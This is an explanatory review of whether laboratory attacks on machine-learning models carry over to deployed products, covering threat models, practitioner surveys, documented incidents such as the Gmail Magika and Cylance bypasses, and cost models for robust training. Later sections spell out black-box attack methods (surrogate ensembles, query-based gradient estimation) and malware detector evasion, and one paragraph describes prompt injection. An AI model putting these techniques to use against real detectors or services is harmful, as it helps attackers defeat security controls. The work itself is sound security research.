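# Whether laboratory attacks on machine learning work against deployed systems

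## From a model in the laboratory to a system in use

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models. Attackers can fool a model with crafted inputs, corrupt it through its training data, or use queries to copy it or expose the data it learned from. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, counts more than 11,000 references on the subject between 2021 and July 2024. It notes that researchers have shown many of the attacks only in research settings, often on models they held themselves. In a deployed product, the model sits inside software that the attacker usually cannot see, and somebody may be monitoring the logs. Whether a laboratory attack still works therefore has to be determined separately for each product.

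### Adversarial examples and other attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. Take an image classifier f, which turns a picture x into a label, and a picture that it labels correctly. The attacker looks for a change d, with one number for each colour value in the picture, such that

‖d‖ ≤ ε and f(x + d) ≠ f(x).

The norm ‖d‖ measures the size of the change d, and ε is the largest size the attacker allows. If the norm is the largest entry of d, ignoring sign, and ε is 8/255, then no colour value moves by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice.

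Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, ran this very case on ResNet-18, a standard image network, with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On untouched photographs the network was right 93.07% of the time. They then applied projected gradient descent, an attack for someone who has the model's parameters. The parameters let the attacker compute the gradient of the loss L (the measure of error that training pushes down), which shows for every colour value whether raising or lowering it would make the model more wrong. The attack moves all the values a small step α in the harmful direction, clips the result so that it stays within ε of the original, and repeats:

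x(t+1) = Clip[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ],

where y is the correct label. Accuracy fell to 2.25%. A second attack used only the model's outputs, trying random square-shaped changes and keeping those that helped. That one left accuracy at 42.67%, which is still a bad day for a classifier, though a much better one than 2.25%.

*Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, gives three reasons why this bounded setting became the field's standard: it fits many kinds of system, makes attacks easy to construct, and roughly tracks what people can perceive. It fits real attackers less well. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) drew on a study in which they had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They concluded that most relevant attackers cannot make tiny changes to the numbers a model receives, and that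 attackers don't have to keep their changes tiny anyway; someone trying to get past a face check, for example, can wear a wig.

In an evasion attack, the attacker feeds an adversarial example to a trained model. Evasion dominates the research, although practitioners worry more about poisoning and model theft, according to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025). In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training, for instance by adding altered examples to the training data so that the model learns to misread any picture with a certain small mark. In model theft, or model extraction, the attacker queries a model to learn its parameters or reproduce its behaviour.

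In membership inference, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. A simple version uses the model's error on that record. Training lowers a model's error on the examples it sees, so an unusually low error suggests that the record was among them. If the training data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, membership alone reveals the diagnosis. In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them. This works because the application joins its own instructions and the untrusted text into a single prompt.

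### What the attacker knows

A threat model describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the model's parameters and black-box otherwise. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a grey area between the two, where the attacker might know the model's architecture but not its parameters.

An attacker without the target model's parameters can query it and adjust the input based on the outputs. Each query uses up part of the query budget, the number of inputs the attacker can send before cost, rate limits or detection stops the attack. Alternatively, the attacker can build the attack on a surrogate model, their own stand-in for the target, and then try it on the target. If it succeeds there too, the attack transfers. Attacks can transfer because models trained on the same task tend to have partly overlapping boundaries between classes,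 and so make some of the same mistakes.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems, because companies guard their parameters closely. That seems generally right, but the exceptions matter to the companies that run those systems. Google published Magika, a model that identifies file types, and also used it with the same parameters in Gmail's malware scanning. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, could therefore mount a white-box attack on a component of Gmail, with Gmail's permission.

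A threat model can also look modest but require the attacker to know a great deal. Eykholt and colleagues examine an attack that Xu and colleagues published in 2023 against a model that flags improper access to patient records. The imagined attacker is a nurse or doctor who has the detection model's parameters and knows all or part of the hospital's access log. The attack hid the improper request 77% of the time with the whole log and 70% with only part of it. Eykholt and colleagues calculate that this part contains about 24,749 requests in an average week, whereas a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of 140. Someone with the access needed to learn the rest would probably be on the hospital's technical staff, and could bypass the detection model altogether.

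### One input, stage by stage

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a vision model err when it appears in the scene. Suppose someone sticks one on a stop sign, and a car with a driver-assistance camera approaches. Several stages separate the patch from any effect on the car, and a typical laboratory study includes one of them.

The first obstacle for an attacker is the camera. In the CIFAR-10 case the attacker added d directly to the stored numbers, but an attacker at the roadside has to print a patch, which the camera then captures through glass, at an angle, in whatever light there is. Systems that accept uploads lack this protection, since the attacker controls the file itself. Evtimov and colleagues found that having to go through a camera makes attacks considerably harder but not impossible. The protection also fails if the attacker can bypass the camera. In 2018 fraudsters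 in China got past a tax service's face check with a modified phone that fed images directly to the software.

Next the software preprocesses the image. Preprocessing is anything a system does to an input before passing it to the model, such as resizing, cropping or compression. Shrinking an image can blur away a pattern tuned to individual pixels. This problem doesn't arise in studies that give a model pictures already in its input format. An outside attacker also may not know which operations the product applies. But preprocessing can sometimes make an attack easier. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file of any length, so an attacker can ignore the rest.

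A laboratory study does examine a model, but rarely the one in the product. The product's model may have a different architecture or training data, or may have changed since last month. Nasr and colleagues measured how much even a small difference lowers an attack's success rate. With ten bytes changed, their attack fooled Magika about 90% of the time when they built it on the target itself, but 35% of the time when they built it on a copy that differed only in its random starting point and the order of its training data. Training several surrogate models and attacking them all together brought the rate most of the way back to 90%.

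A deployed system seldom acts on the model's output alone. Ordinary program code applies rules to it, such as ignoring detections below some confidence, requiring the sign to appear in several consecutive frames, or comparing the result with a map. A study that scores single images leaves these rules out. The omission is serious for video, because Evtimov and colleagues saw predictions on physical adversarial examples swing widely from frame to frame, close to the attacker's aim in some and far from it in others. In Gmail, checks on a file's name can block an attachment or send it to a particular scanner before Magika's output has any effect, and the researchers had to arrange their test so that this output affected the result.

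After applying its rules, the system acts. The car, for example, displays a stop sign, brakes, or does neither. A malware attack also depends on the recipient's computer, which must still be able to open the altered file and run its contents. Nasr and colleagues ignored this requirement in their first experiment, then repeated the work with changes that kept files in seven common formats intact. A study that runs only the first kind of experiment can report a high success rate for files that would do nothing.

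Last, someone may be watching. The driver can see the stop sign. An online service can log queries, slow down or block an account, and pass doubtful cases to an analyst. The usual threat model, as Eykholt and colleagues describe it, treats the system as isolated, static and unable to respond. It also assumes that every query has the same small consequence for the attacker, although a failed attempt to get malware past a scanner may get the attacker's account closed. Evtimov and colleagues report that attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even with thorough knowledge of every component and all the model's parameters. Some products also return no answer at all. A hospital's access monitor, for example, need not show a nurse whether it has flagged her.

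### Success against the model and against the system

An attack succeeds at the model level if it changes the model's output on single inputs or video frames, and at the system level if it changes what the whole product does. An attack can easily succeed at the first level and fail at the second. For example, a patch may hide a stop sign in a third of the frames, but the car still displays the sign throughout because it keeps detections from the other frames in memory.

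The difference between a model and the system around it can also favour the attacker. Gmail's scanning, as Nasr and colleagues describe it, first looks for the signatures of known malware, then uses Magika and other tools to identify the file's type, and then sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. The researchers fooled the file-type check, which sent the file to the wrong scanner, so they did not have to fool the right one, which is harder. Their evidence against the model is broad. It covers 1,130 files across 113 types, plus seven formats on which changing 13 bytes was enough in 90% of cases. Their evidence against the whole system is a proof of concept in which Gmail delivered one malicious PDF to an account the researchers controlled. This shows that the attack could get through Gmail's scanning, but it does not give a success rate for the whole system.

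When no one has measured the whole system, it is tempting to estimate the result by multiplying. Here is an invented example. An attacker designs 100 patches on a surrogate model. Half of them, 50, transfer to the car's model. Of those, 60% survive the car's preprocessing, which leaves 30. Half of the 30 survive the camera, leaving 15, and 40% of the 15 fool the model for long enough to satisfy the rules. So

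0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06.

Six patches in a hundred work, though no single stage stopped more than 60% of what reached it.

Each figure is a conditional probability that applies only to the patches that passed the earlier stages, so rates from separate papers cannot simply replace it. Suppose that half of all patches survive a camera, but that the 30 remaining are mostly large, bold designs, and 90% of such designs survive. Then 27 get through, and 40% of 27 is about 11, nearly double the earlier answer. An attacker's chance of success can also be much higher than the chance per attempt. An attacker who can try 20 patches, each with an independent 6% chance, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.94^20, or about 71%. Real attempts are rarely independent, since whatever defeated the first patch probably defeats the next, and the calculation assumes that nobody notices the first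 19.

The multiplication also describes only one route into the system. A deployed system can be weaker than the laboratory model because each added component is one more thing to attack. In the systems that Evtimov and colleagues examined, the vulnerabilities often came from the program logic that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate would not have removed them. If one model fails to stop an invalid input, the models after it receive data they weren't designed to handle, a problem that no experiment on a single model would reveal.

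### Three questions

Discussions of whether an attack is "real" tend to run together three questions that call for different evidence.

One careful demonstration is enough to show that an attack can work on some deployed system. Nasr and colleagues showed this for Gmail as it was at the time. Google has since deployed a defended model, against which a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds 20% of the time.

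To find out whether an attack works on most deployed systems, researchers need to test it on a sample of products chosen before the results are known. A demonstration on one product is not enough, and neither is a list of demonstrations, because failed attempts presumably go unpublished more often than successes. Eykholt and colleagues observe that an attack paper has only to show that a weakness exists, while reviewers expect a defence to hold against every attack. Readers who mistake evidence that a weakness exists for evidence that it is widespread will overestimate the danger to any particular product.

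Evidence that attackers use these methods has to come from incidents. Vassilev and colleagues list several malware and email filters that researchers evaded, but add that these demonstrations did not lead to attacks in the wild. In the one phishing detector they describe where evasion did turn up, the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and computed no gradients. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, found that security incidents involving machine learning are less common than other security incidents, while *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* warns that they are significantly more frequent than many practitioners realise. Both could be true, and either way a low count is weak evidence that an attack would fail. The usual explanation for the low count, which Nasr and colleagues repeat, is that an adversarial example is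 rarely the easiest way for attackers to get what they want. Whether that holds depends on how hard the other ways are.

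## Who attacks, and with what access

The first step in judging a published attack is to compare the access its threat model assumes with what an outsider can do to the system. The engineers who run a product can usually make that comparison themselves. For AI systems in general, the most useful figures come from a survey of practitioners.

### How much access outsiders have

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey conducted between April and July 2023. The researchers questioned 271 people who worked directly with AI models or their data, leaving out those who only used products such as ChatGPT. They recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and online communities, and did not pay them. Each participant picked one project and reported whether a third party could reach its training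 data, parameters, inputs and outputs. Only about half of the participants had models in production, so some answers describe systems that attackers could not yet have encountered.

Grosse and colleagues then counted how many participants reported the access needed for each of the six attacks that researchers study most. They counted backdoors, where a certain mark in the input makes the model err, separately from other poisoning. In attribute inference, another of the six, the attacker uses the model's parameters to work out a sensitive property of the training data.

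| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Participants who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | Parameters and inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | Inputs | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Parameters | 4.8% |

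Attacks that need only queries are possible against about a third of the systems, and attacks that need parameters or training data are possible against about one in twenty. In these shares, a skipped question counts as no access, and a quarter of participants skipped at least one of the four access questions. Among those who answered all four, about 44% let outsiders only send inputs and see outputs, and about a third gave them no access.

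The low figures for training data and parameters leave out indirect access. An attacker who can't change a company's training data directly may be able to change the web pages it came from. About 17% of the participants whose training data was closed to outsiders had taken more than half of it from public sources. Nearly half of all participants fine-tuned a model that someone else had built. An attacker who can guess which model that was and download it has a good surrogate model without seeing the product's parameters.

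Whether an attack works also depends on how many queries the system allows. Grosse and colleagues compared their participants' answers with two overviews of the literature. Of 11 black-box evasion attacks, 2 needed fewer than 100 queries, 8 needed between 100 and 1,000, and 1 needed more than 1,000. Of 40 extraction attacks, 10 needed over 100,000. Of the participants' systems, 36.5% allowed no queries, 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, and 15.6% set no limit. Only 13.3% fell between fewer than 100 and no limit.

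Grosse and colleagues correctly conclude that research concentrates on query numbers that are rare in practice, but this matters less than it seems to because an attack that needs 500 queries also works against a system with no limit. Counting every system that allows at least as many queries as the attack needs, an attack that needs 100,000 queries could run against about 17% of the systems, one that needs 1,000 against 24%, and one that needs only a few against up to 44%. Cutting an attack from 1,000 queries to a few can nearly double the number of systems it threatens. A company can also impose or lift a limit quickly, so a security assessment shouldn't rely heavily on the current setting.

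Participants who knew more about AI security did not report tighter access, and neither did those from larger companies. Grosse and colleagues suspect that the business model or the application determines who can query a system. If so, a customer can't infer from a supplier's expertise that access to its model is restricted. The survey covers only the access routes that participants knew about, and an attacker may know others.

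An attacker who can send inputs to a deployed system may still be unable to experiment on it. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes Facebook's layered spam defences as an example. Suppose a spammer wants to post a pornographic image with a link. The first layer looks for automation and blocks the rapid, repeated queries that most black-box attacks depend on. The next checks whether the account is fake or stolen, and another checks whether it behaves like a spammer's account, for example by acting unusually fast. A classifier examines the content only after these checks, and research papers typically attack this classifier.

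Spammers blocked by Facebook usually can't tell which layer of its defenses blocked them. Facebook may remove the post, ban the account, show a puzzle that is hard for software to solve, or wait before acting, and the same post may get different responses at different times. A survey would count this as a system that accepts inputs from anybody. But an attack that improves its input a little after each response needs quick, consistent responses, which Facebook doesn't provide.

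### What the research papers assume

Apruzzese and colleagues also examined all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks, although many companies keep their data in tables and may use simpler models. Most (63%) studied images, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers are clearly active. Only 20% included experiments on a real machine-learning system, and 27% never mentioned cost. Reviewers at these conferences presumably care more than most about realistic attackers.

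The data in these papers also differ from company data. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, more than half of the participants had models with at most 1,000 input values, while even a small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072. An earlier review covered 16 papers on poisoning, and in 13 of them the attacker changed between 10% and 30% of the training data. If a company takes 5% of its data from the web and collects the rest itself, an attacker who controls only web pages cannot change 10%. Some newer attacks need less than 3%, so they are a more realistic threat to this company.

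Papers use threat-model labels inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues found one paper that called an attack white-box although the attacker lacked the training data, and another that used "grey-box" for an attacker with almost exactly the same knowledge. The black-box attacker in one paper had no data with which to build a surrogate model, while the black-box attacker in another already owned models trained for the same task. "Access" to training data can mean permission to read it or permission to change it. To judge whether a paper's attack applies to a product, a reader needs to know what the attacker could read, change and observe at each component.

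There are still good reasons to study very powerful attackers. A defence that withstands someone who knows everything should also withstand someone who knows less, and Evtimov and colleagues point out that even closely guarded secrets leak. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this and don't object to the individual papers, but they complain that most papers grant the attacker the same generous conditions, so researchers learn little about weaker attackers.

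### What attackers do instead

Apruzzese and colleagues examined the records of a commercial phishing detector to find out what real attackers do. The detector uses several image models to identify logos, login forms and resemblance to known sites, and sends pages it cannot classify confidently to human analysts. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. Among those that imitated the 40 most popular targets, it could not confidently classify 9,174. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that someone might have altered to fool the detector.

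The phishers' methods were simple. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped it or other material on 20, and left the company's name out on 16. Phishers have used such tricks against text-recognition software for decades, and none requires computing a gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't prove how a phisher made any particular page.

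The search was also limited because the analysts received only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence. A well-computed adversarial example would be classified as harmless with high confidence, so it would never reach them. The study is therefore good evidence that crude tricks are common and work at least partly, but much weaker evidence that refined ones are absent.

Based on their work on deployed systems, Evtimov and colleagues also judged unsophisticated attacks to be more likely than computed ones, and just as hard to defend against. For example, if a cloud service accepts image files, an attacker can send a different picture altogether. So even if real attackers don't compute gradients, a company's model may still be unsafe.

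Attackers choose crude methods largely because they take less effort, which researchers tend to measure in queries. A 2021 contest illustrates the problem with that measure. Contestants had to rewrite the code of ten phishing pages so that each page looked the same in a browser but all seven detectors gave it a phishing probability below 0.1. They could send unlimited queries and saw the score each time, which is far more access than a phisher usually has.

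Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used 320 queries, and the fourth-placed team used 9,982. The winners made their final submission on day 42, though they spent part of that time watching their rivals. A contestant working alone finished on day 12 with 608 queries. The winners relied on expert knowledge of web code, while the fourth-placed team had apparently automated most of its work. For an attacker who pays for labour but gets queries free, the attack with 9,982 queries may well have been the cheapest.

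Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued in 2022 that building a tool to produce many different attacks that share no recognisable mark takes more resources than computing an adversarial example. Software that writes code has improved a great deal since then, so building such a tool probably takes fewer resources now.

### Documented incidents

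Many of the cases that people cite as proof of a real threat come from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) reviewed its cases in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They dropped those with no detailed account elsewhere and those in which people had done everything by hand, then added some well-known research, which left eight cases. Three were academic experiments. In another three, outsiders had found a weakness and reported it to the company; one of these companies was a face-recognition firm that had left its code and training data open to anyone. Of the last two, one was a clear crime and the other was Google's accusation that Microsoft's search engine copied its results, which Microsoft denied.

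In 2019 the researchers Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini demonstrated an attack on Cylance, an antivirus product that combined a learned detector with a list of trusted software to help avoid false alarms. They worked out the contents of the list from the product itself, then inserted strings that the list relied on into malicious files, and the product judged the files harmless. They needed no remote queries, because anyone could install Cylance at home. The method was older and simpler than gradient attacks. In 2005 other researchers had described how to get spam past a filter by adding words typical of honest email. Raff and colleagues, who are generally sceptical of robust models, count the Cylance attack as a case where little besides a robust model would have helped.

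Adding strings works because it leaves the malicious program itself alone. Small changes of the kind that fool an image classifier would be much riskier. If a colour value in a photograph goes from 100 to 103, the result is still a photograph. In a program file, the byte 100 may be part of an instruction, and 103 in the same place may be a different instruction or no valid instruction at all, so the altered program may crash. An attacker with a malicious file x therefore needs an altered file x′ such that

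f(x′) = harmless and run(x′) = run(x),

where f is the detector and run(x) is what the program does on the victim's computer. In practice the two need not behave identically, as long as the malicious part still works. There is no limit ε on the size of the change, since the victim never looks at the bytes. This makes the attacker's problem harder in one way and easier in another. Attackers can't nudge every byte, but they can add a great deal of material that the program never executes. They can also "pack" the program, which means compressing or encrypting it so that it unpacks itself when it starts. Packing tools are easy to get, and Raff and colleagues consider them a simpler way past antivirus software than anything involving machine learning.

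The attack on Proofpoint's email filter is closer to what researchers usually study. The attackers trained a surrogate model on metadata that Proofpoint's product placed in the emails it processed, and the attack they built on the surrogate transferred to the real filter. This too was a demonstration that ended in a report to the company. Raff and colleagues consider the risk low because, according to Proofpoint's own security notice, the attack did not affect other parts of its detection. The company has an interest in describing its product as still working.

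The crime is the fraud mentioned earlier, against the face check of a Chinese tax service. Raff and colleagues report that the fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes (synthetic video of a real person) to pass as other people, and took $77 million through invoices in those people's names. They needed the deepfakes because the check looked for signs of a live person. The face-matching model correctly matched the faces it was shown to the people being impersonated, so the fraudsters did not need to make it err.

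*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) mentions a face-recognition fraud against the Chinese payments company Ant Group, which may be the tax fraud under another name. Lists of incidents can easily count the same event twice in this way. The paper also mentions attackers who poisoned the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it labelled harmless files as malicious. With the possible exception of the VirusTotal attack, researchers carried out the incidents that used methods from the research literature, and the people who were after money used cruder methods.

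### The case against robust models

A robust model is one that an attacker can't reliably fool, usually because its developers trained it on adversarial examples. Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should not build one yet. Training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. They kept this conclusion in the version they published in 2025.

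Their argument rests on a small cost model. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model errs no more often on attacks than on anything else. The ordinary model's error rate is then (1 − p)(1 − A) + p, and the robust model's is 1 − A + z. If every mistake costs the same, the robust model is better when

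z < A · p.

If the ordinary model is right 95% of the time and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it must be right at least 94.05% of the time. Extra training costs make the condition stricter. If they come to D per prediction, the robust model pays for itself only when each mistake costs more than D/(Ap − z), where A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and z is the accuracy given up. With a loss of 0.5 points and an extra cost of one cent per prediction, a mistake must cost over $2.22.

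The assumption that all mistakes cost the same does much of the work here. Raff and colleagues themselves say that it isn't realistic: a borrower whose loan was approved by mistake may repay it, whereas a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. If an attack costs r times as much as an ordinary mistake, the condition (leaving training costs aside) becomes

z < rAp / (1 − p + rp).

With r = 100 and the other numbers unchanged, the robust model is worth using even if it loses 47 points of accuracy. If attacks are a hundred times rarer, at one input in 10,000, the acceptable loss falls back to about 0.94 points. So the recommendation depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do, which for the most part nobody has measured. Raff and colleagues used their judgement to estimate both for different kinds of attack.

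By that judgement, evasion is realistic for attackers without full knowledge of the model, and poisoning is not. They call white-box attacks impractical because someone with that much access has easier options. For example, a person who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the medical record. They also doubt that anyone would steal a model instead of building one. The mass distillation of commercial language models has since contradicted this.

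For most companies they recommend cheaper measures, such as requiring a payment card at sign-up, adding rules written by people, and retraining often enough that an attack soon goes out of date. They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. They also expect that, as companies improve their ordinary security, attacking the model may become the easiest way in.

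### Attacks that leave no record

One reply to Raff and colleagues is that attacks may seem rare because nobody is looking for them. The best evidence for this comes from Mink and colleagues, who interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and one considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Almost none had tested a model against an attacker before release, only one had put a defence in place, and none monitored a model for attacks.

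Mink and colleagues attribute this mostly to the participants' employers. Clients and managers didn't ask for such defences, courses didn't teach them, and it was unclear whether the security team or the machine-learning team was responsible for them. Technical obstacles add to the problem. In the product Evtimov and colleagues examined, engineers had to keep old versions of a model running until a new one had processed enough data, so known weaknesses could persist for a long time.

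These participants may have been right to go without defences. Mink and colleagues recruited them on a freelancing site, and many of them forecast sales or valued property, where it is hard to see who would attack. The one participant who worked in defence intelligence said that his team saw such attacks all the time. But the interviews undermine any count based on practitioners' reports, including the estimate in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* that such incidents are less common than other security incidents. People who don't monitor their models can't report attacks on them. Grosse and colleagues also asked how detectable attacks were, on a scale from 1 to 100, but left the question out of their analysis because the answers centred so closely on 50.

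Public records miss even more attacks. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that companies notice one attack in four, recognise one in four of those as an attack on a model, and publish one in ten of those they recognise. There would then be one public report for every 160 attacks. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, held more than 1,600 reports. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched it, they got 2 results for "evasion" and 6 for "adversarial machine learning". These counts are consistent with either very few attacks or a great many. They are also four years old, so they don't cover later prompt injection incidents.

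How much the scarcity of reported attacks proves depends on whether a successful attack would come to light in some other way. Stolen money eventually shows up as a loss in somebody's accounts. Malware that gets past a scanner infects computers, and the people who clean them up can study the file. Security companies gain publicity from announcing a new technique, so if criminals regularly computed adversarial examples to hide malware, someone would probably have said so by now. The scarcity of reports is therefore evidence that the risk from evasion with visible damage is low. It is poor evidence about model extraction and membership inference, because these attacks don't impair the model and the victim may never notice a loss.

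Another explanation for the low count, suggested by Grosse and colleagues, is that few systems give outsiders the access an attack needs. Their figures support this for white-box evasion and poisoning, but not for black-box evasion, which is possible against about a third of the systems. If black-box evasion is rare, the main reason must be that attackers have easier methods or little to gain, and either could change even if the system doesn't.

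An organisation can reduce some of this uncertainty by estimating how often its own model is attacked. Raff and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of the model's predictions by hand. If reviewers examine 3,000 predictions and find no attack, the organisation can be about 95% confident that attacks make up less than 0.1% of its inputs (the limit is 3 divided by the sample size). The reviewers must be able to recognise an attack, which is easier with a blurred logo than with a program file. The check can also rule out only frequent attacks. If one attack does as much harm as a thousand ordinary mistakes, a rate of 0.1% would still justify a robust model, and a fraud on the scale of the Chinese tax case might involve too few inputs to show up in a sample of 3,000.

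## Fooling an image service with few queries and unknown preprocessing

A commercial image service such as Google Cloud Vision accepts a picture from anyone with an account and returns labels, usually with confidence scores. An attacker who wants it to mislabel a picture can alter the picture to fool surrogate models and rely on the effect transferring to the service, or can query the service repeatedly and use its answers to guide the changes. Transfer needs few queries or none but often fails. Repeated querying works reliably against a bare model in the laboratory but can take thousands or millions of queries per picture.

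### Building the picture on other models

Models trained on similar pictures learn similar things about how dogs look, so they share some mistakes. Other mistakes are specific to one model because they come from chance details of its training, such as the random starting point. A change that makes a dog look slightly more like a wolf to one model will therefore often fool another, but a change that exploits a model-specific mistake won't. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that adversarial examples transfer even between models trained with different techniques.

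With only one surrogate, the attacker can't tell which of its weaknesses are accidents. With several, they can look for a single change d that raises the average error of all m models:

(1/m) · [L₁(x + d) + L₂(x + d) + … + Lₘ(x + d)], with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

With four surrogates, a change that exploits a quirk of one surrogate raises only one of the four terms, while a change that exploits a weakness they share raises all four. The search therefore tends to find shared weaknesses, which the target is more likely to have too. Nasr and colleagues used this method to recover most of the success they had lost against Magika.

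The attacker also needs data to train a surrogate. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) got it from the target. They had the target label about 100 pictures of handwritten digits and trained a surrogate on the results. They then computed the direction in which the surrogate's output changed fastest for each picture, moved a copy of each picture a step that way, and had the target label the copies. Each round doubled the collection, so six rounds turned 100 pictures into 6,400. Pictures made from random noise had been useless for training the surrogate, but these worked because they lay where the surrogate's output was changing, which is where the attacker most needs to know the target's output.

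After 800 queries to each service, an attack by Papernot and colleagues fooled a model hosted by Amazon on 96.19% of altered digits, one hosted by Google on 88.94%, and one hosted by MetaMind, a smaller company, on 84.24%. These services let customers train models on their own data, and the researchers had trained all three models on MNIST, a public collection of small grey digits. The results are therefore weak evidence about a product that Google trained on its own photographs. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 (ε = 0.3), or about 76 steps out of 255, which would be plain to see in most photographs. When the researchers trained a target of their own on adversarial examples of that size, only 1.31% of the attacks still transferred.

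*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested four image services whose models the providers had trained: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud). The researchers combined different surrogates, training methods and attack algorithms into 180 settings, applied each setting to the same 200 photographs, and sent the resulting 36,000 pictures to the services. Because these services return several labels per picture, the researchers counted an error only if no label for the right object was above a confidence threshold. They also counted how often the service gave the same wrong label as the surrogate. The averages below cover the settings that used ResNet surrogates.

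| Service | Right label missing | Surrogate's wrong label present |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% |

An attacker who picked a setting at random would fail more than three times in four, even against the most vulnerable service. The real effect may be even smaller, because the rates are shares of all pictures sent, which may include photographs the service mislabelled before they were altered. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these numbers, because they chose the thresholds and matched the labels by hand.

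Several laboratory rules for choosing a surrogate failed against these services. A network of medium depth could beat both shallower and deeper ones, although earlier studies had recommended simple surrogates. No architecture was clearly best, whereas earlier studies had found that examples built on VGG, a family of image networks, transferred to every target. Widening the gap between the surrogate's raw scores for the wrong label and the next most likely one did not reliably help either.

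One laboratory finding that did hold was that algorithms that take a single large step transferred better than those that take many small ones. The simplest single-step algorithm removed the right label about 7 percentage points more often than its many-step version. Presumably the small steps fit the picture too closely to quirks of the surrogate model. The algorithm that does best against a model in the laboratory may therefore not be the greatest threat to a deployed service.

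*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports a much higher success rate against Google Cloud Vision. Its attack succeeded on 91% of 100 photographs, with an average of 2.9 queries each. The rate is higher partly because the attack used 20 surrogates and searched for a combination that worked on the target, and partly because it only had to change the top label to succeed.

When Mao and colleagues sent AWS a photograph of a baseball, the service returned "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. If only the top label matters, a change that moved "Sphere" above "Sports" would count as a success, even though "Baseball" would still be on the list. The 23% success rate is the relevant one for a company that blocks a picture whenever "weapon" appears anywhere in the labels, and the 91% success rate is the relevant one for a company that files pictures under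 their top label.

### Estimating a gradient from the answers

If no surrogate is good enough, the attacker can estimate the gradient of the target itself. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, do this with random directions. Let P(x) be the score that the service gives picture x for the label the attacker wants. The attacker draws n random directions u₁ to uₙ, each with one random number per colour value, and computes

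g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ,

where σ is a small number and the sum runs over all n directions. Each direction takes two queries. If moving along uᵢ raises the score, uᵢ enters the sum with a positive weight, and if it lowers the score, uᵢ enters in reverse. A direction that makes no difference drops out.

For small σ, the difference in brackets is about 2σ(∇P · uᵢ), so g is roughly the average of (∇P · uᵢ)uᵢ. The numbers in each uᵢ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so this average approaches the true gradient ∇P as n grows. With few directions the estimate is rough, but the attacker only needs a direction in which P increases. The attacker then runs projected gradient descent with g in place of ∇P, re-estimating g at every step.

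Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries to estimate each gradient. Testing every colour value upwards and downwards would have taken 536,406, because a colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 of them. They attacked Inception v3, a public image network trained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), and allowed each colour value to change by up to about 13 steps out of 255. The attack counted as a success only if the network gave a particular wrong label chosen at random. It succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 photographs, with a median of 11,550 queries.

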